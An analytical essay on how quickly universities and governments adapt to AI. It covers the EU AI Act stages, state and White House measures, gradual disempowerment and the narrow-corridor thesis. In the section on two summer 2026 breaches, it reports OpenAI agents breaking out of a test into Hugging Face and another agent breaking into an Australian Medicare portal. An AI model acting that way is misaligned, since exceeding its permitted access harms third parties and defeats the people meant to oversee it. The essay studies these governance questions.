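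Munger (2026), in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects universities to survive in an altered form, citing Cutler and Glaeser's history of how they have reinvented themselves. But he argues that people who accept lower pay in return for tenure do so partly because nobody can then tell them what to do, and that they will resist AI by reflex. He fears that many social scientists will try to ban it from research. He relies mostly on his knowledge of his own profession, and the wide range of practice in Chicago's laboratories suggests that professors differ more than he allows.

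Munger also gives the best argument for universities to remain slow in some ways. Academics have measured democracy, economic growth and voters' opinions consistently for decades. Few companies would pay for this work, and a hostile government can easily cut it. V-Dem's ratings, for instance, are useful because researchers can compare them across a century. A university that reorganised itself around each new AI model would struggle to maintain records like these. This is a good reason to protect long projects, but it hardly justifies keeping take-home exams that AI can pass.

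Akhil Bhardwaj predicted in *Universities should not be adopting AI to automate their own absurdities* (October 2026) that AI would bring more policies, forms, tracking and oversight posts, with faculty doing much of the extra work. He sees this already in Britain's assessment system. The worry is reasonable, since MIT's proposals include several new committees and roles, but instructors do need help redesigning their courses. His prediction could be tested by recording how many hours professors spend on AI paperwork before and after the new posts exist.

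Robbins thinks universities are using their monopoly on degrees to delay change. She compares them to the British Post Office, which controlled the telegraph and saw little need for telephones in 1879 because it had plenty of messenger boys. By 1970, only 35% of British families had a phone, compared with 90% in America. Her best current evidence is a Digital Education Council survey of more than 45,000 students and faculty in 35 countries, in which only 29% of students thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them in using AI. In the United States and Canada, the figure was 17%.

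The survey shows that universities are behind but can't show that a monopoly is the reason. Thousands of universities award degrees and compete for students, while the Post Office had no such rivals. All of these universities benefit from employers' willingness to treat a degree as proof of ability, but MIT's committee reports that many employers already give more weight to their own tests and interviews than to grades. An employer can drop a degree requirement in a week, while a university that approved a redesigned four-year degree in 2027 and enrolled the first students in 2028 would produce its first graduates in 2032.

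## How fast governments have responded to AI

Governments writing rules for AI have to guess at future needs, much as a university that redesigns a degree in 2027 has to guess what its graduates will need in 2032. Governments that act early know little about the harms they want to prevent, but if they wait, companies and customers may already depend on the technology.

### Two problems of timing

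The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but can't foresee which changes the technology will need. Once the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive because people have built so much else around the technology. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

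Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, recommended decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. By this standard, an early rule is an advantage only if the government can still change it when it learns more.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and other scholars argue that there is a "pacing problem", in which technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. They also argue that laws tend to assume a technology will stay as it is. The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies. Passing laws faster wouldn't tell a parliament what to put in them, and even a parliament that knew exactly what it wanted could take six years to pass it.

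While a new law is pending, old laws still apply, sometimes with odd results. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright law gave them a strong reason to act. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

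### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act is a broad law, and the date of every stage is on record. According to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had been publishing plans for AI since 2018. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then had to agree on a common text. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and Future of Life Institute's *Historic Timeline* record most of the stages up to 2024.

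| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal | Doublings of AI task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 0 | 0 |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | 20 | 2.8 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 | 3.7 |
| December 2023 | The two sides reach a deal | 32 | 4.5 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 | 5.6 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 | 6.5 |
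| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 | 7.3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 | 9.1 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 | 11.3 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside products | 87 | 12.5 |

The last column assumes that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Nagar and Eaves use the same rate to contrast fast technology with slow law. At that rate, task length would double about 12 times between the proposal and the last date in the table, a more than four-thousandfold increase. The faster rates METR has measured since 2023 would produce considerably more growth.

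At a constant rate, the number of doublings is just the number of months divided by seven, so it adds only a sense of scale to the dates. It also measures what AI can do in tests, while much of the act concerns what AI does to people. The harm from a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants depends mostly on how many employers use it, and a ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) is still relevant when AI can write longer programs. The doublings matter more for rules on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, because a safety test designed for the models of 2023 may miss what the models of 2028 can do.

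Madiega (2023), in *Artificial intelligence act*, explains that the Commission's original proposal for the act focused on specific uses of AI and the risks of each. Its high-risk category includes tools that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan. This scheme fits a program built for one purpose, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT can do many different tasks, from writing poems to sorting job applications.

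The Council adopted its position on the AI Act about a week after ChatGPT came out, and left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for the Commission to settle later. Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for companies that develop these models. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The final law has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models whose "high-impact capabilities" could pose a systemic risk, according to a briefing by the European Parliament (2024).

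The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, but the proposal did not cover general-purpose models, which became the most urgent subject. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The early start still helped, because in 2023 the negotiators could add a chapter on these models to the existing bill instead of starting a new one.

### Postponed duties and new powers

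Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. A provisional deal followed on 7 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Postponing the rules took about seven months, compared with 39 months to bring the act into force.

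The European Commission said the new dates would help ensure that technical standards were ready before the rules applied. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies had been worried about the August date because they lacked standards and guidance. The Commission's explanation is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that its hiring tool is accurate enough until somebody has settled how to measure accuracy. But it also means Europe still lacked the technical details more than five years after the Commission proposed the law.

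The same package made the act stricter in one respect. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social media platform X after sexually explicit images manipulated with its Grok chatbot appeared there. The Council and Parliament then added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, in effect from December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

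Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

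The EU's AI Office used its powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office sent one set of questions, about safety and security, to developers including makers of some of the most advanced models, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, and if the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

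In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

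### Faster routes

Other governments relied less on legislation or had fewer people to persuade. The table measures time from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the public became widely aware of general-purpose AI.

| Response | Working from | Months after ChatGPT | Legal force | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 11 | None | Test models that companies agree to share |
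| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | 37 | Binding | Make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2026, when enforcement began | 44 | Binding | Demand documents, test models, order changes and fine |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | 46 | None | Commit six companies to controls and outside audits |
| US–China channel | Announced September 2026 | 46 | None | Let the two governments exchange information about incidents |
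| New York's frontier AI law | January 2027 | 49 | Binding | Make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents |

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Neither step required an act of Parliament. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, hired researchers who could test the newest models. Nagar and Eaves call it the world's leading institution for AI testing. They recommend its approach because technical information often reaches governments months or years late. The institute is therefore a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma, but it can't block the release of a model, only advise against it.

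Other governments set up similar bodies with the same limitation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). In December 2025, Australia announced an institute with A$30 million in funding and no statutory powers (IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*).

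Some American states have passed binding rules. A California senator introduced a bill on the most powerful AI models in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. He signed a narrower version a year later, only after its sponsor had dropped the stricter demands, and it took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and all three laws mainly require disclosure.

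States also faced federal efforts to limit their AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws within 90 days, but National Law Review reported that this work had stalled. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a 269-page draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have to undergo an independent audit every six months and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

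A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split up their draft. Eleven bills cleared the science committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had not yet had a hearing.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special committee on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it so that states could keep stricter laws, and her Republican co-author had not yet agreed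 to the changes. Public concern can therefore put AI on the agenda without removing any of the points at which a bill can be blocked.

The White House moved faster by asking companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). It creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

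After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. The companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). If they keep to these dates, outside auditors will be at work three months after the signing, much sooner than any statute could have required. Under the accord, the government cannot penalize a company that misses a deadline.

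In October, Trump had also announced a government task force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government needed its legislature's approval. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, but it doesn't limit the AI that either country builds.

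### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents tested how quickly governments could learn of a problem and act on it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to stay within a test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

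By the end of July, according to Soares, American lawmakers were proposing that developers include a way to shut down their models. A European association of small technology companies complained that the EU had said nothing in response. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August. In September, about eight weeks after the disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. The White House accord, which calls for companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems, came 75 days after the disclosure.

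The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of its agents' runs.
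- It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later.
- The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.
- The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and announced an investigation (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). By then 97 days had passed, and OpenAI had not told the government for the first 83. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He said the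 company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without its email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

Most of the delay therefore came from the government's lack of information, not from the slow lawmaking that Marchant describes. A private company held that information, and the government's own monitoring had missed the intrusion. Passing laws faster would have shortened those 83 days only if one of the laws had required OpenAI to report the breach.

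Once the Australian government knew, it moved quickly by the standards of ordinary policy. It set up a task force to review AI-related incidents and consider whether anyone had broken the law (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models. But the bill is not due in parliament until 2027, and the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation, saying they had received no formal report of a crime (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

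The breach gave ministers a reason to move faster on a law they had already promised. The government had dropped its plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI in December 2025, but in July 2026, before it knew about the breach, it said it would legislate after all. In August the legal scholar Henry Fraser criticised the government's record of "delay, reactivity, and fragmentation" and described most of its new safety priorities as old initiatives that it had neglected.

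### Early, or weak and late

Governments have responded to AI quickly compared with most of the historical cases. Britain appointed paid factory inspectors 31 years after its first factory act, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. The EU took 63 months to propose, pass and begin enforcing rules for general-purpose models, while OSHA averaged 93 months for a single workplace standard. Governments also acted before AI had caused anything like the poisonings that led to America's 1938 drug law. Albanese called the direct consequences of the Medicare breach minor.

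Governments compare less well with the past if the count starts earlier. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's applications. The EU's duties for such tools are now due to apply in December 2027, more than nine years later. Historical lags are also a lenient standard if AI does speed up technical progress tenfold, because 63 months would then bring more than fifty years of change at today's rate.

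Critics can also point out that the quickest responses had the least force. Britain's institute was working within a year of ChatGPT because ministers could create it themselves, and the White House accord needed only willing signatories. The binding laws took at least three years and mostly require companies to disclose information. The EU has gone further, but it postponed the duties that would affect the largest number of ordinary businesses. Tsebelis's account of veto players would predict this pattern, since a rule that imposes burdens gives more people a reason to refuse it.

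On the evidence so far, governments have been early to study AI and ask companies to cooperate, but late to acquire the power to compel them. As a result, they depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face for basic facts in June and July 2026. Governments will also need people to use any new powers. When Australia announced its plans, Prins Ralson, head of the country's professional body for technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents.

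A delay is not always a failure by Collingridge's standard. The omnibus showed that the EU could amend the AI Act within months, which is valuable if the first rules turn out to target the wrong things. The ban on AI-generated sexual images shows that the EU can also use this flexibility to tighten the law. The ban addressed a harm anyone could recognise, and legislators could add it to an act that already had a list of prohibitions and authorities to enforce them. It also had few open opponents. A rule that made a company hold back a profitable model would have many more opponents, and its supporters might have to argue for it before any harm had occurred.

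## Whether faster lawmaking would be enough

A parliament that could pass an AI law in a week would still need a reason to pass it. Voters who want a company to hold back a profitable model have some leverage over the government because it needs their votes, taxes and work. Some researchers expect advanced AI to remove much of that leverage. If they are right, a faster legislature might only serve other interests more quickly.

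### Three premises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without an AI that seizes power or a politician who plans a coup. Their argument about states has three premises:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes, and staff the army, the police and the ministries.
2. AI could take over most of this work, and the profits it earned could replace most of the taxes.
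3. A state that no longer depended on its citizens would feel less pressure to serve them, even if it went on holding elections.

People control a government explicitly by voting and implicitly because it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit control may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and the rest from company profits. A policy that made people 10% poorer would cut its revenue by 8%. If AI companies came to supply 90% of revenue, with wages and spending supplying the other 10%, the same policy would cut it by only 1%. The government might still care about its citizens' incomes, but it would have much less financial reason to.

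Governments would have strong motives to automate their armies and ministries. A country that kept people in those jobs could fall behind a rival that didn't, and software doesn't take bribes or build up a power base of its own. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could make the problem worse, because people would then depend for their living on a state that hardly needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues include faster democratic processes among their remedies, but they think much more is needed. They doubt that even direct democracy would be enough, because AI could also shape voters' opinions. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

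The second premise is a forecast and could be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Jones and Tonetti's weak links are another reason for doubt, since people who did the last essential tasks could bargain very hard. That would not help everyone else, because if a state depended on 50,000 technicians, that dependence would give it a reason to please only them.

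### Strikers, soldiers and the vote

The first premise is about the past, so historical evidence can test it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had little reason to believe that the payments would continue once the threat of unrest had passed. The vote was a more credible promise because it gave the poor a say in later decisions.

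On this account, people won the vote because they were dangerous, but the danger came partly from being needed. A strike hurts owners because they need the workers, and a riot is frightening partly because the soldiers might refuse to shoot. AI could weaken both threats.

The theory fits some extensions of the vote better than others. In 2009 the political scientist Adam Przeworski compared suffrage reforms around the world and found that governments tended to give poorer men the vote under threat of revolution, while votes for women had more to do with parties seeking supporters. About half of today's voters may therefore owe their rights largely to competition between parties. Democracy was also supposed to bring redistribution, but Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude that it does not uniformly reduce inequality after tax.

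Military service has also helped people win rights. When Parliament widened the British franchise in 1918, it let servicemen vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But a mass army was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men and never let them choose a government. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but many in the South could not vote until after 1965.

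The decline of mass armies is more relevant to AI. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made huge armies practical in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, the United States ended its draft in 1973 and France released its last conscripts in 2001. None of these countries took the vote away from men when it no longer needed them as soldiers.

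Some gains did shrink. Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily in the world wars to compensate for conscripting everyone else. The top rate of American income tax fell from 91% in 1963 to 28% by 1988. The end of mass armies was at most one cause of the fall, but the fall is what we would expect if the third premise were true, since citizens kept the right to vote but gained less from it. All three countries still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so only one of the three kinds of dependence on citizens had ended.

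### States that live on oil

Oil lets a government raise money without taxing its citizens much. Political scientists call a country that relies on such income a rentier state, and Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main example of what AI profits might do. Saudi Arabia has no personal income tax and no elected national legislature, but it spends heavily on its citizens' health care, schooling and public-sector jobs. A state that isn't accountable to its citizens may therefore still look after them, for as long as its rulers choose to.

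Comparisons across many countries have produced mixed results. In 2001 Michael Ross examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those which relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Many oil states, however, were already autocracies before they discovered oil. Ten years after Ross's study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals.

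Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found its first big oil field in 1969, and it remains one. Its government puts the oil money into a fund, follows a rule that limits how much it can spend from the fund each year, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana, which has depended largely on diamonds, has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. Its ruling party lost one in 2024 and handed over power. Venezuela's oil-funded democracy lasted about forty years before an elected president, Hugo Chávez, began to dismantle it.

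Today's democracies would already have parties, courts and a free press when AI wealth arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. This makes Norway a better guide for them than Saudi Arabia, and its example supports the view that constitutions and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners are further evidence that the vote can protect people the state doesn't need. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, but politicians are still afraid to offend them.

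Neither case is as extreme as the second premise. Norway still relies on its people for most of its work, much of its revenue and its conscript army. Pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. A country where hardly anyone's work mattered would have no majority of workers to defend everyone else.

Inequality is another danger. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that democracy may not last in very unequal societies, because it costs the rich more there and gives them a stronger motive for a coup. If AI's profits went to a few owners, those owners would have more to gain from ending democracy just as everyone else became less able to defend it.

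But people could gain leverage over governments before they lost it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that widespread job losses could cause unrest and political instability. If AI replaced office workers some years before it could replace soldiers and police, governments would face many angry voters while still needing people to keep order. Citizens would probably get the best deal from their governments in those years.

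### The narrow corridor

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that has grown too strong for its citizens, but a state can also become too weak to protect them. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only while state and society are roughly equal in power. They call a state that overpowers society a despotic Leviathan, and one that cannot keep order or provide basic services an absent Leviathan. The corridor lies between these two, where state and society each keep growing stronger in response to the other.

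*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to score countries on both kinds of power. It placed Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China and Iran on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near zero on both scales. The results largely agree with the book, but they are weak confirmation because the models may have learned the book's classifications from their training data.

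New technology can shift the balance. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research by van Noort, who argues that factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies responded with social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence to push the balance in both directions at once.

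A state could become too powerful because AI would make surveillance so cheap. An AI system could review every camera feed live, whereas police now look through recordings after somebody reports a crime. Governments could then enforce every law to the letter, including laws that only work because officials use their discretion. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which human drivers often do and police mostly allow. Control could also become more concentrated, since a ministry run by one large AI system might answer to very few people.

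A state could become powerless if AI spread faster among citizens and companies than through government. People could use it to set up financial arrangements or false identities that no official could untangle, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any regulator could follow. Criminals or insurgents could also use it to organise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slower governments will by default break up or shrink to a few core functions.

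To stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues propose several kinds of reform:

- Encryption and related tools would let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without revealing the rest.
- Human officials would supervise AI agents and remain accountable for what they did, and researchers would work on making the agents' decisions easier to inspect.
- Governments would try out new institutions on a small scale and rehearse for advanced AI before it arrived.
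- Citizens would take part in decisions more often, perhaps through a "digital twin", an AI model of a person's views that could speak or vote for them.

These reforms can work against one another. Privacy tools that protect dissidents from an overpowering state also make it harder for a weak state to catch fraudsters. Bullock and colleagues accept this and suggest that the law could allow officials to override the protection in narrowly defined cases. Much would then depend on who defines those cases.

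Bullock and colleagues think people might reasonably let a digital twin stand in for them if it matched their views 99% of the time, but even that error rate could change the result of a close vote. Suppose 50.5% of citizens support a proposal and everyone votes through a twin. If the twins of 1% of the supporters wrongly vote against it and no other twin makes a mistake, support falls to 49.995% and the proposal fails. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a bias shared by every copy of a model would not. Voting through twins would also leave out the arguing and organising by which people form their views. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, make the more general criticism that research on improving democracy with AI relies on strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works.

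### Bureaucracies are messier than the forecasts

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise Bullock and colleagues. They think that forecasts about superhuman AI treat government as a means of carrying out a leader's orders, which AI would simply make more obedient. Officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that have no common measure. In the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians. No formula settled how to weigh tyres for farmers' trucks against tanks, and a better computer would not have found one.

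Farrell and Shalizi treat AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. All three work by simplifying a complicated world, which always leaves something out. Statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A human official who meets an unusual case may rethink the policy, but an algorithm may misclassify the case with high confidence.

Rulers who relied on AI could be badly misinformed. China's leaders already judge provincial officials partly by economic statistics, which the officials manipulate. If the leaders turned to reports written by AI, the officials would try to manipulate the documents that the AI read. Under Mao, inflated harvest figures led the central government to take grain it wrongly believed was surplus, and more than 30 million people starved. Repression also deprives a government of the evidence it would need to predict unrest,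 because people who are afraid to protest leave little data. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

They are persuasive about the limits of central control, and OpenAI's failure in July to keep its own agents inside a test, two months after they wrote, also supports them. But a government could be incompetent and still not need its citizens. Mao's officials had a disastrously false picture of the harvest, and the regime survived. An autocrat also doesn't have to work out how to weigh tanks against tyres, because he can simply decide. The objection therefore weakens the idea of an all-seeing state more than it weakens the argument about dependence, because a clumsy automated state might be just as unresponsive as a competent one.

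Some of their claims also concern current language models. They expect later systems to share the basic weakness with rare cases, which is plausible but hard to establish in advance. They also allow that people may already be living through large changes that they cannot yet describe. Farmers in nineteenth-century Illinois, for example, knew that Chicago's new system of grading grain was cheating them, but they struggled to explain how.

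### Officials who can refuse

An order passes through many people before it is carried out, and each of them can refuse, delay or leak it. Dean Ball, the main drafter of President Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote shortly before joining the White House in 2025 that leaders would soon be able to give a command to millions of AI agents and see them all obey at once. Ball, whom Farrell and Shalizi quote at length, connected this to the theory that the president should have complete control of the executive branch.

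Suppose an unlawful order needs twenty officials to carry it out, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If twenty copies of one AI model hold the same posts, they will probably all comply or all refuse, and the chance that the order goes through rises to 90%.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant. Enough members got into the building to hold a vote, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave part of the credit for this to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

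Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and sent the troops in under other commanders. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons. For decades, registrars in the American South stopped Black citizens from registering to vote, and Congress eventually let the federal government send its own examiners to register them. Soldiers have overthrown elected governments as well as protected them, and an automated army that obeyed only lawful commands would be a safeguard against coups.

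Developers could try to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. This would help a great deal if it worked, but only if the person giving the order could not have the system retrained or replaced. Disobedience alone is also little protection, because AI systems can disobey for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

### Which parts of government to speed up

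South Korea's democracy survived that night because the legislature acted quickly while soldiers were slow to act. Reforms to speed up government could aim for the same combination. Legislatures, courts and auditors, which restrain the people in power, would benefit from being able to meet, investigate and decide within hours. But procedures for arresting people, dismissing officials or postponing an election are safer if several human beings have to agree to each step.

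Much of government falls in between, and there it matters whether a decision gives people something or takes something from them. When the American tax office sent out its payments in 2020, speed did little harm, because officials could correct a mistaken payment later. Speed did serious harm in Australia, which automated the recovery of welfare debts in 2016. Staff had previously checked each suspected overpayment. The new system, known as Robodebt, skipped most of these checks and sent unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of people before the government ended it.

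Moving slowly is also risky. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that if government adopts AI too slowly, bad actors will outmaneuver it, and that if it moves too fast, it may enable surveillance. A country that kept every procedure slow to protect liberty could gradually leave the corridor because its state became too weak.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the order of reforms matters as much as their speed. Citizens have the most bargaining power while the state still needs them, so rules on who owns AI's profits and which posts humans must hold should come before governments automate their police and armies. A fast legislature would be very useful for passing those rules in time. Other safeguards can be small and cheap. A benefits agency could let software approve claims immediately, but require a named official to sign every refusal and give the claimant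 thirty days to appeal before the refusal took effect.

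## Whether slow institutions also slow AI down

When a benefits agency requires a named official to sign every refusal, AI can take over less of its casework. Hospitals, courts and banks have similar rules, and their staff have established habits. If AI adoption depends on changing these rules and habits, AI can't affect society much faster than institutions change. Legislatures and universities would then have more time to adjust than the pace of technical progress suggests.

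The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They expect AI to become far more capable, but they don't think its capability will determine the pace of change.

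### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product (innovation) and getting people and organisations to use it (diffusion). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the adaptation of organisations and the law.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
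|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Products are less reliable than the methods are capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

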